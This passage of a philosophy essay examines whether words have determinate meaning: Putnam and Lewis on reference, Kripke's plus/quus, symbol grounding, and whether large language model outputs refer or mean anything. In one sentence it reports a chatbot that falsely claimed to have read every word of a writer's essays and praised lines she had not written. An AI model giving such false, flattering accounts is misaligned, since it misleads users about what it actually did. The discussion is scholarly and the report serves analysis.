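Lewis doubted that causes were enough, and preferred a constraint that depends on the things people refer to. Most collections of things are miscellaneous, but a few reflect real similarities and differences in nature. He held that these few are more eligible to be what our words mean. In his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making what we say true with giving our words eligible meanings.

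Eligibility comes in degrees. The most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less eligible the longer their definitions in terms of these would be. Lewis ranked four classes from most to least eligible: silver things, metal things, green things and "grue" things. "Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term, which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. A speaker can still refer to a jumble by describing it explicitly, as Lewis did with an object composed of some coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe.

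This gives a reason to reject the strange interpretation of our small language. That interpretation is less eligible because of the meaning it gives the verb. "Is asleep" is a more natural property than "is the proxy of someone who is asleep", which we can define only by mentioning sleep and adding a list of proxies. The names make no difference, since Ann and Bo are equally eligible as people. This also restores the possibility that an ideal theory is false, because the interpretations that would make it true may all use ineligible meanings.

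The proposal works less well for rabbits. Lewis conceded in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less eligible than rabbits. He expected some moderate indeterminacy to remain anyway, between rival interpretations that have a lot in common. One of his examples was "mass" in Newton's physics, which may refer equally well to either of two quantities that later physics distinguishes.

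Putnam described Lewis's elite classes as "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in such a ranking. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that Lewis invented it only to escape the paradox, but argues that it has severe limitations. Words like "draft" and "report" are far removed from physics, and it is hard to see how anyone could compare the lengths of their definitions in physical terms.

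Putnam later gave up the position his argument had led him to, but not because he thought his reasoning was mistaken. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he wrote that the argument relied on assumptions that almost all philosophers since Descartes had shared, including his critics, and that we should reject some of these assumptions.

### Plus and quus

The third argument, which Kripke presented in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), begins with one person doing arithmetic. Many readers doubt that the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held the views in the book, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's description of the book's subject as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".

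Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that if you want to use "+" as you did in the past, you should answer 5. He claims that by "+" you always meant a function called quus, which Kripke defined as follows:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have worked out so far fits both functions. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. The sceptic asks what makes it the case that you meant plus. He is not claiming that you have forgotten how to add or that 68 plus 57 might really be 5. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen points out that the problem applies to expressions of every kind. Sugden's puzzle about deleting until Friday and archiving afterwards concerned what observers should expect from a signal,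 whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what a word like "delete" already meant.

The sceptic assumes that if you meant plus, some fact about you makes 125 the answer you ought to give, and then rejects each fact that might do this. Your past answers can't be enough, because you gave yourself only "a finite number of examples" (Kripke, quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*). It doesn't help to say that you were following a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, put them together and count the result, because the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant something that agrees with counting except when one of the heaps contains 57 marbles or more. No particular feeling accompanies addition and not quaddition, and even if one did, it wouldn't determine what you should do with a new pair of numbers.

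Kripke allowed the sceptic's opponent to appeal to anything in a person's history or mind, whereas Quine restricted the relevant facts to observable behaviour. Kripke's argument therefore doesn't depend on a behaviourist premise. Saying that plus is the simpler hypothesis doesn't answer it either. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for those hypotheses to be about.

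### What you would have said

A more promising answer is that you meant plus because you were already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke made three objections. First, your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115, but she means addition and gets it wrong. If her meaning were whatever function matched her answers, she could never make a mistake. Third, a disposition is a fact about what you would say, whereas meaning plus is supposed to determine what you should say.

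Defenders of the dispositional account have refined it to answer the first two objections. Someone who says 115 is usually also disposed to withdraw it when she checks her working or counts the marbles, and this second disposition fits plus rather than the function that matched her mistakes. Large numbers are less of a problem if a calculation is considered step by step, because anyone who can add two single digits and carry has the abilities each step requires, even if she would run out of time or paper during a long sum. Defenders can then say that she means the function she would compute if nothing interfered, just as physicists describe how a ball would roll without friction.

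Kripke thought that such idealisations were either empty or circular. Nobody knows what we would say if our brains were large enough to deal with enormous numbers, and we can't stipulate that we would give the correct answers, because the account is supposed to explain which answers are correct. This objection is less convincing for the steps of a calculation, since physicists can use the idealisation of a frictionless world without knowing everything about such a world. The refined account plausibly explains how adders differ from quadders. It explains less fully what they ought to say, because it still has to show why the answer that survives checking is the right one and not just the last one the speaker would give.

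Lewis's idea of eligibility offers a different way to exclude quus. The definition of quus includes an arbitrary exception at 57, so plus is the more eligible meaning unless something in your use of "+" counts against it. Your dispositions would then have to narrow down the candidates, but they would not have to exclude every alternative to plus.

### The appeal to the community

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means plus. His sceptical solution instead explains when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, and why saying so is useful. A teacher says that a child has learned addition when the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough. A customer who asks a grocer for five apples relies on him to count as she does. If the grocer began to give bizarre answers and wouldn't accept correction, people would stop saying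 that he meant addition.

On this view, someone considered in isolation has no standard for her answers except what seems right to her. Belonging to a community changes this because other people can disagree with her. That explains how people use words like "mistake" and why it is useful for them to check each other's answers.

Appealing to a community doesn't explain how the community itself could mean plus. A community has also worked out only finitely many sums, and it is also disposed to make mistakes. If everyone came to answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57, nobody would be left to say that they had misunderstood their own word. Wright (1984) finds that a community can't secure objective meaning any better than a solitary speaker can, though he thinks it can support a weaker notion of correct and incorrect usage.

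*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes a tension in Kripke's claim that this was the most radical and original sceptical problem in philosophy, since he also drew analogies with Quine, Goodman and Hume. The problem does resemble Goodman's "grue", which also fits all the cases examined so far and diverges from "green" afterwards. But Goodman asked which predictions our evidence supports, while Kripke's sceptic asks whether our words had a definite meaning when we described the evidence.

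### What a shared code would settle

If these arguments succeed, they also apply to people who share a code. Suppose the manager and her assistant write a codebook that says what "report" and "delete" mean. The entries consist of words, so we can reinterpret them too. If they teach each other by examples instead, the examples are finite and fit more than one rule. So in this respect, meaning is no more determinate for people who share a code than it was for Mrs Malaprop's or Kurt's hearers, who lacked one.

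However, the arguments don't show that codes are useless, since in this case a convention can bring coordination without giving each word a unique reference. Ann, Bo and Cy could still coordinate by using sentences about who is asleep, because the permutation leaves every sentence true in the same circumstances. The permutation also doesn't affect Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust, which isn't defined in terms of what single words refer to.

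Plus and quus are a more serious problem for conventionalists, because they revive the objection about sentences that nobody has used. Lewis could appeal to eligibility to choose between a convention of using "+" for addition and one of using it for quaddition, but then the convention alone would not fix the meaning.

Ordinary communication doesn't seem to require that each word have exactly one referent. Suppose we interpret "the old reports" in "Delete the old reports" as referring to proxies for the files, and reinterpret "delete" to match. The assistant still carries out the order by deleting the same files, so the manager has no practical reason to care which interpretation is correct, if either is. But she has reason to care how the words in "Delete the old reports with the drafts" are grouped, because the two groupings are satisfied by different actions. Quine's and Putnam's arguments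 don't justify the assistant in treating that choice as arbitrary.

People do need to agree about the cases that come up, and Kripke's problem has a familiar practical version that doesn't require an invented function like quus. Suppose that every report in an office has been a written document until a colleague saves a video of herself presenting her results. A year later, one assistant may take "the old reports" to include the video and another may not, although they have always agreed before. Their past use of "report" may favour one answer, for instance if they always cared about the results and never about the format. If it doesn't, the manager can decide what counts as a report from then on, and the assistants can coordinate again without having discovered what the word had meant all along.

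## The view that words need a connection to the world

A codebook written by the manager and her assistant would explain words with other words. That would help people who already speak English, but not a reader who knew no language. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described this difficulty in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who has no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to other strings, so she might memorise the whole book without discovering that one of them stands for horses.

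Harnad's problem grew out of Searle's Chinese room (1980). Searle, who can't read Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, as the instructions require, and passes back characters that the people outside read as sensible answers. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand a language merely by following such rules.

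Searle's argument was about understanding, and he directed it at artificial intelligence in general. Harnad asked what could make the symbols themselves meaningful, whether or not anything understood them. He thought this problem had a solution.

### Learning some words from things

Harnad's solution was that a learner gets some words from the things they stand for and the rest from definitions. A child who picks berries learns by trial and error, tasting some sour ones along the way, to detect the features that distinguish ripe berries, such as colour and softness. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad calls this direct grounding. She can then learn other words from definitions that use words she has already grounded, which he calls indirect grounding.

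To see how much definitions would help her, suppose she has a dictionary that defines just four words, the only ones she needs help with.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| rain | water that falls from clouds |
| water | what falls as rain |
| cloud | what rain falls from |
| puddle | water that rain has left on the ground |

If she has grounded none of the four words, she can't work out any of them, because each definition uses at least one of the others. Grounding "puddle" wouldn't help, since no definition uses it. Grounding "water" wouldn't be enough, because "rain" and "cloud" are each defined using the other. But if she has learned "rain" by standing in it, she can work out "water" and "cloud", and then "puddle". "Rain" is enough because it belongs to both circles of definitions, rain with water and rain with cloud. In general, a learner can work out a whole dictionary of this kind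 if she has grounded at least one word from every circle.

Researchers have looked for the smallest such set of words in real dictionaries. Harnad reports that it can contain as few as 1,000 content words, which are among those children learn earliest. This result assumes that definitions give a learner everything she needs. Someone who knows only that water falls as rain may not recognise it coming out of a tap. So the figure is better understood as a lower limit on how many words people learn from things than as an estimate.

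Coelho Mollo and Millière object that connecting a word with a sensory image only connects one representation with another, and doesn't explain how the image connects with a berry. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A speaker's word "dog" can be connected with dogs, with remembered sights and sounds of dogs, with other words such as "pet", with what her conversation partner means by it, or with facts in a database. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, connects the word with something outside the speaker's own representations. Harnad's emphasis on trial and error partly answers their objection, because a berry is sour whatever image the child has of it.

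### The octopus on the cable

Developers trained the early LLMs on text alone, so those models were in much the same position as the learner with the dictionary. LLMs process text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists, but replacing the word "horse" with a list of numbers doesn't connect it to horses.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It doesn't know English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers in place of the other.

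The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. The form of language is what anyone can observe of it, such as marks, sounds or bytes.
2. The meaning of a form is its relation to something outside language, especially to what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. A system that learns only from text receives only forms, and these don't show what they are related to.
4. So the system can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

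Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked a question about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that LLMs often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the octopus. Many people will still feel that its signals mean nothing in themselves and seem meaningful only because the castaways interpret them. But the new version removes one reason for believing this, since the octopus no longer makes mistakes that reveal its ignorance.

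The second and third steps are both open to question. Whether a sentence needs a communicative intention behind it is a separate issue, and someone who thinks it doesn't can still ask how the octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts. The third step doesn't account for the way that what people write about coconuts depends partly on what coconuts are like. A large body of text therefore contains a lot of information about coconuts, although having that information may not be enough to refer to them.

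### Deferring to people whose words already refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the strings an LLM learns from have natural histories that link them to things, so they are not bare forms. They build on Kripke's account of names, in which a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the person named.

Speakers in such a chain need to know very little. Kripke's example was the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind actually discovered them, but someone who has only this false belief about Peano still refers to Peano, not Dedekind, when she uses his name. She defers to other people, using the name for whoever they use it for. If neither acquaintance nor correct beliefs are necessary, an LLM that has never met anyone might refer to Peano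 in the same way. The octopus's "coconut" might also refer to coconuts, since it comes from the castaways' use of the word. But this depends on whether the octopus or the LLM counts as a member of the community that uses these words.

Kripke required a speaker who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. A causal chain alone is not enough. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, a causal chain connects his use of the name to the emperor, but he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark "Napoleon". It is unclear whether LLMs can have the intention Kripke required.

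Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe several answers. Koch argues that an LLM's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build LLMs to reproduce patterns of past use, which keeps new uses of a name in line with old ones. Pepp argues that no intention is required and that mechanical repetition can pass a name on, as when people refer to something involuntarily. Borg holds that LLM outputs mean what their words mean in the community's language, although LLMs lack the kind of mind that could give words meaning in the first place.

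Koch's answer works well for a question about Peano, but Kripke's aardvark is a harder case. Suppose the owner tells a chatbot about his pet and asks what Napoleon should eat, and the chatbot replies that Napoleon needs plenty of ants. The natural interpretation is that the reply concerns the aardvark, because the chatbot's use of the name follows the owner's. But nearly all the uses of "Napoleon" in its training text concerned the emperor, so a tendency to preserve past use would connect the reply with him. An account without intentions therefore has to explain which earlier use a new one continues. It might do so by identifying the use that the reply depended on. Here that was the owner's, since the chatbot would have recommended something else if he had said that Napoleon was a goldfish.

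New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald regard LLMs as a cultural technology whose words inherit their meaning from human writing. But they point out that LLMs also appear to introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have made out of typed characters. No earlier speaker used those names, so the LLM can't be deferring to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that an LLM has intentions if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes them to it. This resembles the way Davidson's interpreter attributes beliefs to Kurt.

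In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) draws a more modest conclusion from Gareth Evans's work on names. Evans distinguished the people who sustain a naming practice, typically because they know the person named, from those who only use it. Grindrod thinks LLMs can belong to the second group and use names meaningfully, but can't belong to the first. That seems right for "Peano". It also suggests that deference can explain how an LLM's words refer only if other speakers are connected to the thing in a different way.

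### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for that connection inside the LLM. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that an internal state of a system refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so.

The first condition is easy to meet, because every effect carries information about its cause. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke can't be wrong. The second condition is meant to allow for mistakes. In Millière and Buckner's example, a frog has a nerve signal that is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the signal stood for whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if evolution preserved the signal because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and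 the frog makes a mistake when it responds to a bee.

LLMs meet the first condition indirectly, because they learn from people whose writing depends on what the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of books and testimony. But they admit that LLMs depend on such chains completely, and that this is a substantial difference.

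For the second condition, they appeal mainly to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose judges compare two answers to a question about Australia's capital and prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because it is accurate. Training then makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely. Over many comparisons, this favours internal states that help the model give accurate answers. If those states were selected because they carried information about places such as Canberra, they have the function of doing so, although the model can still be wrong, as the frog can.

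But judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they all thought Sydney was Australia's capital, the same training would favour "Sydney", so it arguably selects for agreement with the judges. The claim that the model's states track the facts is plausible when the judges look up the answers, because the facts then explain most of their choices. It is much less clear what those states have the function of tracking if the judges rely on their impressions.

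Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's outputs mean anything, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that an output's impressiveness doesn't determine whether it refers to anything. Simple organisms can have internal states that represent things, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs that represent nothing.

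They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues then found patterns in its internal activity that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they altered a pattern so that it encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. So the model was using this information to predict moves. But Othello is a favourable case, because a complete list of moves determines the position on the board, whereas no list of sentences about coconuts determines where the coconuts are.

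One consequence of the account is hard to accept. If a computer filled an untrained model with random numbers, they could, by an extraordinary coincidence, match those of a trained chatbot. The two models would answer every question identically, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's words refer to anything, because the other model has no history. They compare this with the standard philosophical verdict on "swampman", a perfect copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. A traveller who asked either model for directions would arrive at the same place. If the account is right, whether words refer can make no difference to how useful they are on a given occasion.

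### Meaning as a role among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether meaning depends on reference. According to Millière and Buckner, Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they have no clear referents. They think such terms get their meaning from their place in a network of related concepts. For example, a perpetual motion machine is a machine that would run forever without fuel, and physicists say nobody can build one. LLMs can learn such relationships from text, because people reveal them in what they write.

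This is convincing for some words. Someone who knows that "A and B" follows from A and B together, and that A and B each follow from "A and B", arguably knows all there is to know about "and". It is less convincing for "rain". In the tiny dictionary, the learner could know how "rain", "water" and "cloud" are related without knowing that any of them has to do with the weather. The permutation argument also shows that words can keep all their logical relations to one another while their referents change. Even the role of "perpetual motion machine" depends partly on "machine", a word that does have referents.

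Another problem for the theory is that if a word's meaning depends on its whole network, a change anywhere in the network could change the meaning of every word. It is also unclear whether the statistical patterns LLMs learn amount to inferences. The philosopher Ned Block's influential version of the theory includes the role of concepts in connecting what people sense with what they do. By that standard, "rain" has at most part of the role in a text-only model that it has for someone who looks out of the window and takes an umbrella.

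### Solving the problem or avoiding it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that LLMs don't solve the grounding problem but get round it by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two ways of finding something out. A person can read and interpret reliable texts, or ask an LLM and interpret its answer. In both cases, a human reader connects the words with the world. People also have direct experience of the world, which the LLM route never includes.

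Floridi and colleagues make their comparison partly in mathematical terms. Let h be a person's situation, including what she wants to know. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that a well-informed person in that situation could get from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader gets from the LLM's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the texts support every proposition in the answer. If an airline's chatbot describes a refund policy that isn't in the company's documents, the answer is unsound, and they call this a hallucination.

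They describe a stricter standard for ambiguous questions, under which an answer should include only what is true on every interpretation. If the manager asked a chatbot which files her instruction covered, it could safely name only the three-year-old report with a draft, since that is the only file all four readings include.

This standard compares answers with texts rather than with the world. A sound answer can be false if the texts are wrong. An answer can also be true but unsound, as when a customer-service chatbot writes correct code that has no basis in the company's documents. The standard is useful for judging an LLM's reliability, but it doesn't determine whether the LLM's words refer.

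Floridi and colleagues argue that an LLM learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. They think any internal states that track the world do so only through text that other agents have grounded. But Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the connection is indirect, and Floridi and colleagues allow that the outputs might be described as "grounded but not by the LLM". If so, "Paris" in a chatbot's answer may refer to Paris, and the dispute is mainly about whether the LLM does anything to ground the word.

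Harnad agrees that LLMs lack grounding, but he thinks "cheating" is a better description than "parasitism". People who learn words from definitions rely on other words they have already grounded themselves. LLMs have no grounded words, so he thinks they can't ground words even indirectly, and instead imitate the results by finding patterns in an enormous amount of human text. He adds that a definition can help a learner who has grounded the words in it, even if the source of the definition has not. The child with the berries could therefore learn what a "sloe" is from a dictionary or a chatbot. In practice, then, the reader's grounding matters more than the chatbot's.

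Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, criticises the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. We can't inspect other people's minds to see what their words are linked to, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris because she can answer questions about it, distinguish it from Paris in Texas, and accept corrections. Rhee calls this pattern, together with the memories and experiences behind it, a referential profile. He thinks LLMs may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human language and lacks the perception, memory and responsibility involved in human reference. This suggests that reference could be a matter of degree, with an LLM having more of the profile for "Paris" than for an obscure village, but less than a resident of Paris has. But the octopus in the altered story would also answer questions and accept corrections, so Bender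 and Koller could reply that such abilities are only evidence of reference.

### Models that see images and use tools

Many current AI systems process images, search for information and run computer programs, so they no longer receive only text. This weakens the third step of Bender and Koller's argument, but it doesn't automatically connect a system's words to things. Searle had considered a similar suggestion, that a computer in a robot with a camera might understand, and replied that the camera would only supply more symbols to the man in the room. Floridi and colleagues make a related point about systems that process digital representations of sensor data.

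Coelho Mollo and Millière think images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They doubt that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, refers to anything, because its training rewarded only correct matches. They also consider SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break instructions into simple actions. Its developers didn't train the language model further on whether those actions succeeded, so the robot's movements added nothing to what the model's words referred to. Newer robot models learn from images, instructions and movements together, and their training favours internal states that help the robot succeed. There is a more direct case that those states are about the objects the robot handles.

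In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pictures of the board as well as lists of moves. It performed better than models with only one kind of input, and its internal representations were more robust to irrelevant changes. This suggests that images help a model learn, even though the earlier work indicates that a model can represent the board without them.

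Tools provide another kind of connection. Suppose the manager gives her instruction to an AI system that can list and delete the files in the folder. When the system puts a file's name in a delete command, the computer connects that name with one file and deletes the file. On the selection-based account, this link alone wouldn't give the system's internal states a reference. But if its developers had trained it on tasks where success depended on what happened to the files, those states could acquire the function of tracking files. Harnad would probably not be satisfied, since he requires a robot that can do with things in general what people do with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether reference would belong to the language model, to one of its tools or to the whole system.

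They add that an AI system's internal states might represent features of the world that don't correspond to human concepts. For example, its training might favour a category that includes most reports and a few invoices. The system could then be reliably connected to files and still not mean what the manager means by "report".

### What grounding and convention each contribute

Grounding connects a symbol with things, but communication also needs a convention shared by the people who use the symbol. In the example of the sexton and Revere, both men can connect the lanterns with land and sea, but if they do so in opposite ways, Revere always defends the wrong place. Harnad says that once someone has learned a category, it is trivial to learn which word the community uses for it. That may be true of a child who joins a community that already has a word, but people who have no word yet still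 have to settle on the same one.

A convention can't by itself connect words to the world. Two people could memorise a Chinese-Chinese dictionary and agree to answer any string of characters with its definition. They could follow this convention perfectly without learning anything about the things the characters refer to, such as horses. Lewis's convention of truthfulness and trust requires more, because speakers must try to say "It is raining" only when it is raining, and to succeed they need some way of telling whether it is. His convention therefore relies on a connection to the world, but doesn't explain how people get it.

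However, a convention can spread a connection that some people already have. Most people who talk about quarks have never taken part in an experiment that detected one, and they rely on physicists. Deference of this kind could plausibly explain how an LLM's words refer. It can't fully explain how a community's words refer, because somebody has to be connected with the thing in another way. If everyone in an office used "the Henderson file" for whatever the others meant by it, and nobody had ever had a particular file in mind, the phrase wouldn't refer to anything.

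Even with both, the manager's instruction stays ambiguous. An assistant that can open every file in the folder can see which files it would delete under each reading, but it can't tell which reading she meant.

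## Whether text without an intending author has meaning

The manager's assistant can at least assume that she meant something by her instruction. In *Against Theory* (1982), the American literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels considered words that nobody meant. They imagined waves retreating from a beach and leaving behind the Wordsworth poem about a dead woman that Hirsch had used as his test case.

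According to Bewes, in *What if?*, Knapp and Michaels thought there were only two ways to explain marks that look like words but have no apparent author. Either some agent produced them, such as Wordsworth's ghost or a sea that can have intentions, or they are an accident, in which case they merely resemble words and mean nothing. Knapp and Michaels concluded that what a text means and what its author intended are the same thing.

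Knapp and Michaels go further than Hirsch, who thought an author's will selects one of the meanings that convention permits. They argued that marks without an intention are not language at all, so there are no meanings to select from until someone has intended something. They inferred that critics can't choose whether to read for the author's intention, since anyone who reads a text is already doing so.

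Most people who learned that waves had made the marks would stop asking what the poet was trying to say. Their reaction is good evidence that nobody meant anything by the marks, but weaker evidence that the marks have no meaning in English. A walker who had never read Wordsworth could copy the poem into a notebook and translate it into German, and another walker could correct her translation. Knapp and Michaels can say that both walkers are treating the marks as if someone had written them, but they would then need to explain why treating them that way works so well.

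### What counts as an intention

Bewes accepts that intentions contribute to what a work means but denies that they determine it. His example is Toni Morrison's *Playing in the Dark*, which finds the history of African Americans in books by Edgar Allan Poe, Willa Cather and Ernest Hemingway, whatever those authors intended. Bewes suspects that Michaels would stretch the idea of intention to cover such cases. But if an author's intention includes everything a reader can justifiably find in the work, the claim that meaning is intention no longer rules anything out.

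Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, raises a similar problem about student essays. A student who wants a good grade imitates what she thinks academic writing sounds like. Her teacher can see which phrases she brought from school and which she borrowed to sound scholarly, and the teacher's reading may be the best available account of the essay. But the student wouldn't recognise that account as her intention, and Katz asks what kind of intention a person can have but not recognise.

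Michaels says that a speaker whose joke falls flat has still done what he intended, which was to tell a joke, and that whether it is funny is a separate matter. Jensen Suther replies in *The Dead End of Intentionalism* that nobody can intend to tell a joke without some grasp of what counts as one, which other people help to determine. An intention only to utter some words doesn't depend on anyone else, but it also doesn't make those words a joke. This is a serious difficulty for Knapp and Michaels. The bare intention to speak distinguishes a poet from a wave, but it can't determine what the poem means, and any intention specific enough to do that seems to rely on public standards.

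### The beach in 2023

LLMs are a practical counterpart to the wave poem, because they produce fluent text and arguably intend nothing by it. *Critical Inquiry*'s online forum *Again Theory* (2023) returned to Knapp and Michaels's essay "in the time of stochastic parrots". The term "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues argued that an LLM strings words together by probability, without any communicative intent. Katz notes that on Knapp and Michaels's view, ChatGPT's outputs aren't really texts, and that people who think they mean something are deluded.

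Ted Underwood argued in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* that the success of LLMs supports theories that treat meaning as collective, as the French thinkers Claude Lévi-Strauss and Michel Foucault did. This is nearly the opposite of the view of Bender and colleagues, who had thought it misguided to model language without modelling what speakers intend.

Fluency can't settle whether a text has meaning, since the poem on the beach would be fluent too. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, also warns that the meaning LLMs calculate can look like ours and still have a fundamentally different place in the world. But the waves would produce a poem only by a freak coincidence, whereas an LLM produces English every day because of how people have used English words.

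### Three claims that can't all be true

Stone and Stojnić describe the problem as a conflict between three claims, each of which has something in its favour:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. A text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

In support of the first claim, Stone and Stojnić point to how people use and criticise chatbots. The journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a holiday camp for his children. It listed almost a dozen real ones, and he enrolled his children in one. But when Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays, it claimed to have read every word and praised lines she hadn't written. We can call these claims false only if we know what the sentences mean.

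The second claim follows from Grice's account of meaning and from Kaplan's view that a speaker's intention determines which word she has used.

The third is based on how developers train chatbots. They use a reward model, a program that scores possible replies by what human raters tend to prefer. It need not consistently favour replies that convey a particular proposition. For example, it might favour the word "yes". If a user said that she thought P was right rather than Q, the chatbot would then answer "Yes, it's P" when P was right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q was right. Grice also required speakers to aim at a change in their hearer's mind, but the reward model reflects the preferences of raters who have never met the user.

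### The bat in the window

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept the second and third claims and reject the first. They begin with a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for sports equipment, so the sentence has two possible meanings.

Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that it is a bat. Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, even though her hearers have every reason to adopt the other interpretation, which is true. They conclude that her intention helps to determine what "bat" means on this occasion. If she was repeating a remark she had overheard, without knowing which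 kind of bat it was about, what she said depends on the original speaker's intention.

They find the same pattern in other kinds of sentences. "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase" can be grouped in two ways, like the manager's instruction. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, but only if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age. In each case they think the speaker's intention determines the interpretation, so if an LLM produced the sentence without any relevant intention, there would be no fact about what was said.

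To cover sentences that seem to have only one meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that no string of letters has a meaning in itself. The same string could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which language's conventions apply. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may be speaking British English and talking about a car, or speaking Canadian English and talking about footwear. They think her intention determines which.

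That step is less convincing than the bat example. Where two conventions are in use, something must determine which one applies, but it needn't always be an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her. So her surroundings limit which convention she can follow. And "Madrid" might have meant something else in a language that nobody speaks, but that gives us little reason to think each use of it in English needs a fresh intention to exclude that language.

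### Intentions without inner speeches

Few people consciously decide to follow English conventions before they speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit intentions, which speakers may be unable to put into words. For example, Sita has two concepts she expresses with the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the sports equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", she implicitly intends to communicate that an animal is stuck there. A child can have such intentions without a concept of meaning or convention.

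Since this requires so little, it is fair to ask why an LLM couldn't have implicit intentions too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons:

- Before an LLM processes a text, a program divides it into tokens, which are often fragments of words. The program chooses them because they are frequent rather than because they are units of meaning.
- The same kind of network can learn from images or protein structures. It receives only numbers, and nothing tells it that some of them stand for words.
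- Training rewards an LLM for predicting tokens. If it has implicit beliefs at all, they are about which tokens tend to follow which.
- The token for "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport, so the vector can't determine which of them an output is about.

They contrast this with the way Sita would tell someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers which subway line goes there, and that belief leads her to say so. An LLM calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats the process. They think it has no memories of the subway and therefore can't intend to pass them on.

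### One vector or many

The claim about "bat" is correct only for the first stage of processing. An LLM starts with a fixed vector for each token, then changes it according to the surrounding text. It does this using attention, a mechanism central to the transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs.

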